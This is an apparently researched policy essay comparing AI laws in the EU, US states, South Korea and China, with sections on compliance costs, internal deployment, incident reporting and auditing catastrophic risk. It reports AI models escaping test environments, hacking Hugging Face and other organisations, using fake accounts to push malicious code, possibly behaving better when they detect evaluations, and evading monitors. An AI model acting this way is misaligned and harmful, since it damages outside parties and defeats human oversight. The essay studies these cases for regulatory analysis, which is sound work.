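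xAI will probably have to rewrite its complaint, because legislators have dropped the duty of care that much of it attacks. A challenge to the remaining disclosure duties could be harder. According to PPC Land (2026), a federal court refused in March 2026 to suspend a Californian law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, which xAI had also challenged.

The suit gets some support from an earlier statement by Weiser, who called the 2024 act "really problematic" before he had to defend it in court.

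### What compliance costs

Businesses also object to Colorado's narrower replacement law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, that Colorado published no figures on what its draft rules would cost. He asks for at least 12 months to comply once the rules are final. The draft would make companies name each source of an applicant's data, including the data brokers that their suppliers use. If other organisations hold relevant data, the company would have 15 days to give the applicant a list of those organisations.

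Crenshaw also objects that the draft presumes software influenced a decision whenever a reviewer saw its output and reached the same result. A recruiter who reads an application carefully and happens to agree with the program would trigger the presumption. Crenshaw has a point, but the employer can rebut the presumption with its records, while the applicant has none. New York City let employers decide how much their software mattered, and most published nothing.

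Companies that operate in several states also complain that the rules differ. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules on automated decisions begin on the same day as Colorado's but use a different test. California covers software that substantially replaces a human decision-maker, while Colorado also covers software that assists one. A retailer with shops in both states would have to work out, for each state, whether the law covers its software and what it must tell applicants.

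The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act came with cost estimates for a high-risk system worth about €170,000. The last row of the table comes from the study the Commission ordered from a group led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

| Cost | 2021 estimate |
|---|---|
| Developer: meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 |
| Developer: checking that the system complies | €3,000–7,500 |
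| Deployer: human oversight | €5,000–8,000 a year |
| Developer without a quality management system | €193,000–330,000 to set one up, then about €71,400 a year |

The developer's first two costs total 5% to 9% of the system's value. A quality management system, the internal procedures for designing, testing and correcting products, can cost more than the AI system itself. A medical device maker already has one and can spread the cost over many products, while a start-up with a single hiring program may have to pay for it all at once.

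The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used such figures in 2021 to predict a cost of €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers replied that the think tank had misread their study, because most AI systems would not be high-risk and many companies already had quality management systems. The estimates predate the final text, so neither total is a reliable guide to what companies will pay from December 2027.

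Awards to recognised victims of the Dutch benefits scandal averaged about €40,400 per parent, several times the estimated cost of checking a system. A check that prevented one such case would pay for itself, but New York's audits show that companies can pay for checks that prevent very little.

European legislators accepted part of the cost argument when they passed the Digital Omnibus, but the legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks they only postponed the problem. In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the changes were "more cosmetic than real". This is a little harsh, since the amendments did simplify some paperwork for smaller companies and banks. But the main duties are the same, and a start-up that could not afford them in 2026 may still be unable to in 2027.

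### Why general law needs evidence

Sceptics can reply that applicants would still be protected without AI-specific laws, because discrimination is illegal whether a person or a program does it. But discrimination by a program is hard to prove. The woman in 1,400th place cannot show disparate impact unless she knows that women as a group did worse, and only the retailer and the program's maker have the data to show this. Mobley sued Workday in 2023, and no court has yet decided whether its software discriminated. An AI-specific rule can make a company measure its results before anyone sues.

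Federal investigators could fill the gap, since they can demand an employer's records when an applicant can't. But in April Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in December he issued an order that aims to keep states from taking over the work. Anyone who wants general discrimination law to replace AI rules should therefore want the April order withdrawn.

The administration relies on its existing powers and on companies' restraint to address catastrophic risk. In September 2026 Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies, according to Roll Call. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that companies could "self-police". On 29 September AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A company that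 breaks a voluntary promise may lose customers but has not necessarily broken a law.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give a more developed reason for opposing licences in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and finally organisations rearrange their work around them. A sudden improvement in the method does not speed up the later stages by much, because people and institutions change slowly.

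Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor and stood where the work required it. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which hospitals had adopted relying on its maker's claims. Independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor had also examined about 50 programs that organisations used to make decisions by predicting people's behaviour, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods.

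Some who favor fewer AI-specific laws distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a very capable system can do little damage if people limit what it can reach, watch what it does and keep the authority to stop it. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, because customers won't keep buying a product that ignores instructions.

Their objection to licensing follows from this picture. They use "nonproliferation" for policies that keep powerful models in few hands, such as licences, export controls and bans on releasing weights. They argue that such limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, concentrate power, and leave society dependent on a few models, so that a flaw in one affects many people at once. They prefer resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. For example, a request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether it is for marketing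 or fraud, so they would place the defences in email filters and banks rather than in the model. They also want early-warning systems, accident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. These measures are meant to strengthen public institutions, and several would need new laws.

### The argument in late 2026

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" did not mean harmless or predictable. As evidence of slow adoption, they noted that almost a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used them on a given day. That November they published a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI able to do nearly all human mental work would not be a normal technology if companies built and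 deployed it within the decade. They also agreed that alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, remained unsolved.

The claim about old statistical methods has held up less well. xAI's complaint describes employers using Grok to screen applications and mortgage brokers using it to process loans, both within three years of its first release. xAI had a legal reason to stress these uses, because it could sue only if the act covered Grok. Even so, a recruiter can start using a general-purpose model by pasting applications into it, without building new infrastructure.

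The security breaches of 2026 are a bigger problem. OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face during a test. Lau and colleagues describe further incidents, disclosed in September, in which agents under test breached outside systems, including government websites. Slow diffusion does not protect against harm that occurs before a product has customers. These models also got past the kind of restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on to keep capable systems under control.

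Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that society coped with the breaches of 2026 and that they were useful warnings. The companies disclosed them, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to slow development, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Engineers can also use what they learned to build better test environments.

But resilience works only if society survives the first serious failure and can still learn from it. A bank can restore its records after a cyberattack. In 2020, scientists took about 11 months to get from the coronavirus's published genome to the first vaccine authorised by Western regulators. That was extraordinarily fast, but more than a million people died in the meantime. A deadlier engineered virus could kill many of the people who run the laboratories and hospitals needed for recovery. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, nobody could apply what they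 had learned from the failure.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that estimates of such risks rest on little evidence, and that drastic limits create dangers of their own. Their concern about concentrated power is serious when a government proposes to license every advanced model, but weaker against a temporary limit on one ability, such as detailed help with growing dangerous viruses. Most companies could still build and sell models under such a limit, and governments could use the time to improve vaccines and disease monitoring.

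## Which systems and which stages the laws reach

Whichever approach a legislature prefers, its law has to cover a dangerous model while it is dangerous. Most AI rules start to apply when a company sells an AI system or uses one to make a decision about a person. A model still in testing has no buyers and makes no decisions about anyone, yet OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during testing in July 2026.

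### One model from training to use

Suppose a California developer with several billion dollars in revenue trains a language model using 2 × 10^26 operations. Its staff use the model for six months before the company sells it in the United States, Europe and South Korea. A software company then adapts the model to rank job applicants, and a retailer in Denver buys the resulting program.

California's SB 53 applies from the start of training. The European Commission says the developer of an advanced model must also deal with systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). SB 53 still applies during the six months of internal use, and New York's RAISE Act will cover the same stage from January 2027. The rest of the EU and South Korean rules apply from the sale. Colorado's 2026 act applies only when the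 retailer uses the program to decide about an applicant.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, regulates both uses and models. Companies have extra duties for "high-impact" AI in listed fields such as hiring, lending, health care and energy. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for monitoring and responding to accidents.

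China regulates AI through several sets of rules rather than a single statute. The most relevant are its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which cover services that produce text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Chinese officials are largely concerned with political content and social order, although the measures also forbid discrimination.

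| Law | Trigger | Harm named | Earliest stage reached | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Use, for systems; capability, presumed above 10^25 operations, for systemic-risk models | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights; systemic risk | Training, according to the Commission; lawyers dispute testing and internal use | Military and national security systems; purely scientific systems and models; testing before sale or use |
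| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Training | Lawful federal government activity; information already public; harm to which the model did not materially contribute |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Internal use, expressly | Models with no connection to New York |
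| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 2027) | Use in a consequential decision | No threshold; the act deals with unfavourable decisions about individuals | Supply to a deployer | Any other use |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Use in listed fields; generative AI; at least 10^26 operations, with further conditions | Harm to life, physical safety and basic rights | Development, for the largest models | Systems solely for defence or national security |
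| China's generative AI measures | Service to the public in mainland China | Threats to national security and social order; banned content; discrimination | Preparation for public launch, including the choice of training data | Models that the company does not offer to the public in China |

Colorado's act covers the retailer's hiring program but would not cover a model just because it can help design a virus. SB 53 does the reverse. The EU and South Korea have rules for both, though the EU's term "systemic risk" covers much more than mass death. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) gives harm to democratic processes as one example.

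Duties to report accidents are recent almost everywhere. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted them for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California did so two months later.

### Models used only inside the company

Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI's staff could use GPT-4 for six months before the public could. A company can also keep a model to itself permanently.

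Internal use can be riskier than public use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers often give their own staff models with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Staff may let a model read private code, alter experimental code and start training runs, which no outside customer could allow. If the model sabotaged the training of its successor, there would be no users or outside researchers to notice.

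SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send officials regular summaries. But Kwon and Casper object that neither law defines "extensively", a word that helps determine which internal uses count. The summaries come without the underlying test results, and officials have no independent way to find out which internal models exist. New York's registration requirement will give them a list of companies but not of models. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code and data, but would punish the developer only if it released a model outside the company.

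It is unsettled whether the AI Act covers internal use. Pistillo argues that it does. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service in the EU, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A Californian developer that lets its staff in Dublin use an internal coding assistant could therefore fall under the Act. So could a developer that runs the assistant in California and sends its output to Dublin, because the Act also covers systems whose output people use in the EU.

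Two exclusions limit this argument. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, which would probably not include an assistant that also drafts contracts. Article 2(8), as quoted by Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo concludes that the Act arguably does not cover testing before internal use, but that it does cover internal use itself unless the only purpose is scientific research.

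The argument is harder to make for catastrophic risk because the duties on systemic risk apply to models, which the Act covers only once a developer places them on the EU market. The Act's preamble treats a model as on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. It makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that research on its next model fits this exception. A developer that kept the model and its output in California might not need the exception.

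Even if the laws covered internal models, it would be hard to determine when to assess them. A company updates a public model in distinct releases, but it may retrain an internal one every week and connect it to new tools. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper note that the developer decides which changes are material.

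### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. Whether OpenAI had to tell the EU about the break-in depends on which stage those models had reached.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the EU AI Act probably did not apply to the incident, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal, so Article 2(8) excluded the activity. Küsters also argues that the duty to report serious incidents applies to developers of models already on the market. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, disagree with Küsters about this incident but warn that future ones may not be reportable.

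Whether the exclusion for testing before sale applies may depend on which models were involved. Küsters describes one unreleased model, whereas *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* describes both GPT-5.6 Sol, which Stan calls OpenAI's flagship, and a more capable unreleased model. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, the exclusion would not cover it. The Commission would have a harder case if the incident involved only the unreleased model.

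An official quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic* said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had hacked into three organisations during tests. The companies' notices were private, so outsiders could not tell that the Commission knew. On 30 July, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted a European association of small technology companies complaining that Europe's response "has been silence".

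An informal notice is a poor substitute for the formal report described in actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, because a developer that thinks the duty to report doesn't apply can choose what to reveal and when.

Elsewhere, OpenAI had few clear duties to report. California's definition of an incident usually requires an injury, and New York's law was not yet in force. South Korea requires developers of the largest models to monitor and respond to accidents, but not to report each one immediately. China's generative AI measures did not apply because OpenAI offers no public service there, and Colorado's act does not address hacking.

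In May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had filed no formal report. The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it, according to Euractiv. OpenAI did report another incident that month to the Commission, in which thousands of agents allegedly took over a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

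Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the AI Office judged that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) was still covering the Commission's questions in late November.

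Even if the Act applies, the Commission's strongest powers suit products better than experiments, because it cannot recall a model that has not been sold. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the legal powers exist and that the AI Office needs political backing and expertise. But the recall power he describes applies to models "placed on the EU market", which leaves it unclear whether unreleased models are covered. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until its developer fixes the safety problem, which would have been far more useful in July than a recall.

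### Military and national security systems

The AI Act excludes systems with purely military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it applies to private contractors as well as armies. Legislators justified it partly because national security remains each member state's responsibility. If a police force later uses a military surveillance system for ordinary policing, the system comes under the Act.

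The exclusion refers to systems rather than general-purpose models. A developer that sells one model to both the public and a defence ministry must still assess the model's systemic risks, but the Act does not cover the targeting system the ministry builds with it. The Act would probably not cover a model trained solely for the ministry either, since that model might never go on the open market.

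California's SB 53 has no general exemption for companies with military customers, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. South Korea exempts systems used only for defence or national security, and China's measures don't cover systems that aren't available to the public.

None of the six laws therefore gives a civilian regulator authority over a weapon or command system that an army builds for itself. Armies have their own rules and chains of command, and the laws of war still bind them. But the six laws offer no protection against losing control of a military system. That could be as deadly as losing control of a civilian system, and the military system may be armed.

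### ESM3 and specialised biological models

ESM3 is a family of AI models for designing proteins, made by the American company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Scientists can use it to compare thousands of possible proteins on a computer before making any in a laboratory, which could help them develop vaccines. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, run on the company's servers behind safety filters.

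In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared these abilities with seven steps needed to carry out a biological attack and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based this on their reading of the model's documentation rather than on an experiment, and they cite researchers who think such tools are unlikely to add much danger in practice. An attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and skill. EvolutionaryScale also left viral sequences and listed toxins out of the open version's training data. Even so, biological weapons are one of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice singles out, so it would be reasonable to expect the Act to require some assessment of a model like this.

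ESM3 probably doesn't count as a model with systemic risk under the EU AI Act, because only a general-purpose model can. Such a model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks, whereas ESM3 performs many tasks but only with proteins. The Act's preamble gives some support for including ESM3, since it suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, is general enough. But the preamble's examples of flexible output are text, audio, images and video.

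The Commission's guidelines give further reason not to count ESM3 as a general-purpose model. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3 generates proteins instead. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of models that are not general-purpose.

Training computation is a further obstacle. Qureshi and colleagues give a figure of 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version, which is almost certainly a mistake. The usual estimate, six times 1.4 billion parameters times 771 billion tokens, is about 6.5 × 10^21. The larger figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version, and even that is only about a ninth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a hundredth of the American ones. The smallest version, which is the downloadable one, falls below even the guidelines'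 10^23 threshold, so removing their language requirement alone would not bring it within their scope.

The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. The Act's criteria for doing so mention biological sequences as a type of input or output, so legislators evidently had biological models in mind. But the criteria apply only to models that already qualify as general-purpose.

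Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 now, or it could revise its guidelines, which are not binding. Legislators could amend the Act so that a dangerous specialised model qualifies directly. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls or the proposed Biotech Act. They consider designation the easiest short-term step, preferably together with new guidelines. But EvolutionaryScale could challenge a designation in court, and the Act's wording would give it a good argument. An amendment would take longer but would address the actual problem, which is that a narrow model can be dangerous without being large or versatile. Another example of such a model is the drug-discovery model that researchers adapted to propose molecules likely to be toxic.

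### Published weights and modified models

The AI Act exempts developers who publish a model's weights from preparing the technical documentation required for other general-purpose models, provided the licence is genuinely open and the model has no systemic risk. The full duties apply to open models with systemic risk. SB 53 makes no exception for open models above its threshold.

People who modify a published model mostly fall outside both laws. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 10^25 operations. The MIT researchers who removed a Meta model's safeguards spent about $200. At $2 an hour, that would rent one H100 chip for 100 hours, enough for roughly 4 × 10^20 operations,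 or less than 1/25,000 of the threshold. SB 53 also excludes such modifiers, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required computation.

A high computation cut-off makes sense for a shop that adapts a chatbot to answer questions about shoes. But computation is a bad measure of how dangerous a modification is, since removing safeguards takes little of it. Legislators could impose duties on anyone who removes safeguards, although officials would struggle to enforce them against people who upload altered copies anonymously.

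### Agents assembled from several companies' parts

An AI agent, a system that carries out a long task with little supervision, may combine parts from several companies. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried an improved version at its headquarters, the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

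Selling snacks is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, so few of the Act's rules would apply to the agent. The same would be true of an agent that manages a company's ordinary purchasing. One company might supply that agent's language model, a second might write the software that lets it plan, a third might connect it to suppliers' websites, and a manufacturer might use it. The model's developer would have to assess systemic risks if the model were large enough, but it wouldn't know which tools the agent would have. The manufacturer would know the tools but wouldn't have seen the model's test results. The company that connected the agent to the websites may have no duties under the Act.

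Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem". They argue that the Act's structure depends on three conditions: a system can be defined when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable, and responsibility can be divided between clear roles. An agent that can find new tools during a task fits none of these conditions well. California's SB 53 would also be hard to apply if this purchasing agent caused a serious accident. It counts harm from a model combined with other software only if the model contributed materially, so investigators would have to reconstruct what each part did, possibly from records held by four companies.

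### Developers outside the jurisdiction

Like the AI Act, South Korea's law can apply to foreign developers. It covers conduct abroad that affects the country's market or users, and large foreign companies that meet certain thresholds must appoint a local representative. China can block a foreign service that breaks its rules. Kwon and Casper note that New York's law is limited to activity connected with the state.

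These rules work on companies that want customers in the places where the rules apply. A company that never sells a model in Europe has little to fear from the AI Office, even if someone uses the model to start an epidemic that reaches Europe. A recall from the EU market may protect Europeans from a bad hiring program, but not from a virus that someone outside the EU designs with the same developer's model.

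Developers can also operate in countries with fewer binding rules. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for scoring the policies of seven countries and the EU, including whether they govern serious AI risks. The policies it covers differ greatly in legal force. Singapore relies on non-binding guidance, Britain on existing regulators for each industry, and Japan's 2025 AI act on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, without penalties for companies. The framework scores written policy, not enforcement, so a good score for severe risks would not show that officials could stop a dangerous model.

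A national law can still influence foreign developers if it covers a large enough market, since few companies want to give up European or American customers. It has no such influence over a government laboratory or a criminal group running a stolen model, because neither needs customers.

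## Whether auditors can measure catastrophic hazards

A law that covers the right developer at the right stage is still of little use unless somebody can tell whether the model is dangerous. Auditors can check hiring software for bias by counting its decisions about men and women, but they have weaker evidence about the dangers of frontier models, and most of it belongs to the companies they audit.

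### Two audits, step by step

An auditor who checks the retailer's hiring program for bias starts with the 350 applications the program has already ranked and calculates an impact ratio of 0.70 for women. Missing data may cause her trouble, as it did in New York's Local Law 144 audits, but she has many similar past events to count.

An auditor who wants to know whether a language model could help someone start an epidemic has no past cases to count. She has to imagine how the harm could happen, test the model on a harmless task that resembles part of that process, and infer from the results whether the model could help cause the harm.

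| Step | Bias audit of a hiring program | Catastrophic-risk audit of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | The program advances women less often than men | Someone uses the model to grow and release a virus |
| Collect evidence | Records of 350 real applications | Volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills |
| Calculate | Women's selection rate divided by men's | Success rate with the model, compared with the rate without it |
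| Compare with a standard | Four-fifths, the federal rule of thumb | A limit that the developer chose |
| Draw a conclusion | The program advanced these women less often | A real attacker could, or could not, succeed with the model's help |

A bias auditor draws conclusions about the same people she has data on. An auditor who tests whether a model could help a terrorist has volunteers attempt a harmless task instead of the real one, so she has to assume that the two tasks are about equally hard and that the volunteers try as hard as a terrorist would. Loss of control is even harder to measure, because the auditor needs to know what a model would do if it had a real chance to escape supervision, and she can't safely give it one.

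The bias auditor is also making a prediction if the retailer relies on last year's audit to keep using the program. But next year's applicants will probably resemble last year's, and if they don't, the next audit should reveal the mistake.

The result can also depend on how hard the tester tries. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), published by the auditing company Eticas, gives a worked example using the risk that a model reveals personal data. The figures come from a public benchmark in which testers gave an old version of GPT-4 people's email addresses and counted how often it disclosed them. It never did so without prompting towards disclosure, but it did 51% of the time after testers showed it one example of a model disclosing an address, and 84% of the time after three examples.

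Eticas converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5 and grades the system on its worst result. Here the grade is E, the lowest. Reporting only the 45% average would have hidden the pattern, and an auditor who ran only the easiest version would have reported a perfect record. The cut-offs between severities are the company's own first attempt, so another auditor could grade the same results differently.

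### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 times for help with a dangerous virus, and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the usual 95% confidence level, the tester can rule out any failure rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. To find the limit, she solves

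(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be about 0.3%.

A retailer could accept a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean mishandling about six of 2,000 applications. But at the same rate, if 10,000 people asked the model for help with a virus, it would help about 30 of them. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure. Experiments on people give much higher upper limits. If 40 volunteers used a model in a laboratory and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

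Even these limits hold only if the trials are independent. If the 1,000 requests are 20 questions, each worded in 50 ways, and the model responds the same way to every wording, the tester has only 20 independent trials and the limit rises to about 14%. The formula also applies only to the conditions she tested. A thousand trials without a failure on the easiest Eticas test would not have ruled out the 84% failure rate on the hardest one.

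Failures are much more informative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

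Nine failures in 43 runs suggest a true failure rate between about 10% and 36% under those conditions, enough to establish a serious problem. Even if none of the 43 runs had failed, the true rate could still have been nearly 7%. The testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would behave for ordinary customers. They had also deliberately left internet access on, which made the test more realistic but exposed outsiders to the model. The Institute has since stopped leaving internet access on as standard practice.

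Models may behave differently when they detect a test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the evaluation.

A record can also appear free of incidents because the search of it was incomplete. After the break-ins of July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests and disclosed three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and discovered a fourth incident, from January.

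The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This search provides much better evidence than the first, but it depends on the scan having flagged the right transcripts and on an Anthropic model judging other Anthropic models' conduct.

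### What public benchmarks cover

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to test their most capable models for systemic risks. Developers already report scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that anyone can put to a model. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether those benchmarks measure what the Code requires signatories to test for.

The researchers collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and compared them with the Code's list of 13 capabilities, such as planning over long periods, and nine propensities, such as a tendency to break the law. Experts labelled 597 questions by hand. The researchers then chose the language model whose labels best matched the experts' and used it to label the whole collection. The average shares below give each benchmark equal weight and count only questions relevant to the Code. The shares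 add up to more than 100% because one question can test several things.

| Item on the Code's list | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating false things as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Attacks on computer systems | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 | 0.004% |
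| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

Prandi and colleagues linked 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, to loss of control. Of these, 813 were about misalignment with human intentions. Most of those 813 tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, which a model can describe correctly while still disobeying its operator.

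The tests also measure less than their large numbers of questions suggest. Most of the hallucination questions came from a general-knowledge exam, on which any wrong answer counted as a hallucination. A single benchmark supplied 96.4% of the questions on bias. It covers nine protected characteristics, mostly from a Western point of view, and doesn't fully cover combinations of two, so it might miss a disadvantage specific to Black women.

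The zeros mean only that six well-known public exams leave these subjects out, and other tests may cover them. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding benchmarks and did not count confidential evaluations. Their survey of developers' documents lists a SecureBio benchmark that OpenAI and Anthropic both used, but it is not one of the six. Counting questions is also a crude measure of effort, because one laboratory experiment with 80 volunteers can reveal more about biological risk than 10,000 multiple-choice questions. Still, a developer that submitted only these public scores would tell the AI Office almost nothing about loss of control.

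Evaluators have since added other kinds of tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, METR (2026) published an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, one of the subjects with no questions in the 2025 study. Its tests included an open-ended research project and a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR had ten working days of access for its own tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

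These tests are going out of date quickly. A commentary on Anthropic's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning models score too close to the top for the tests to measure further improvement. A saturated test also can't support a claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR likewise concluded in November that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

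### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (here, a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment the company doesn't know about, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if one does. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, such as covert capabilities being stronger than the company believes or dangerous abilities appearing suddenly as models grow.

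Layers of protection reduce risk most when they fail independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a model is secretly misaligned and a 20% chance that the safeguards fail. If the two are independent, the combined risk is 1%. But a model that can hide its goals from testers may also be good at getting past monitors. If the safeguards fail 80% of the time against such a model, the combined risk is 4%. An assessor therefore cannot just multiply each layer's separate chance of failure.

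*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of whether the risk from Anthropic's models really was low as of July. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but did not change its conclusions.

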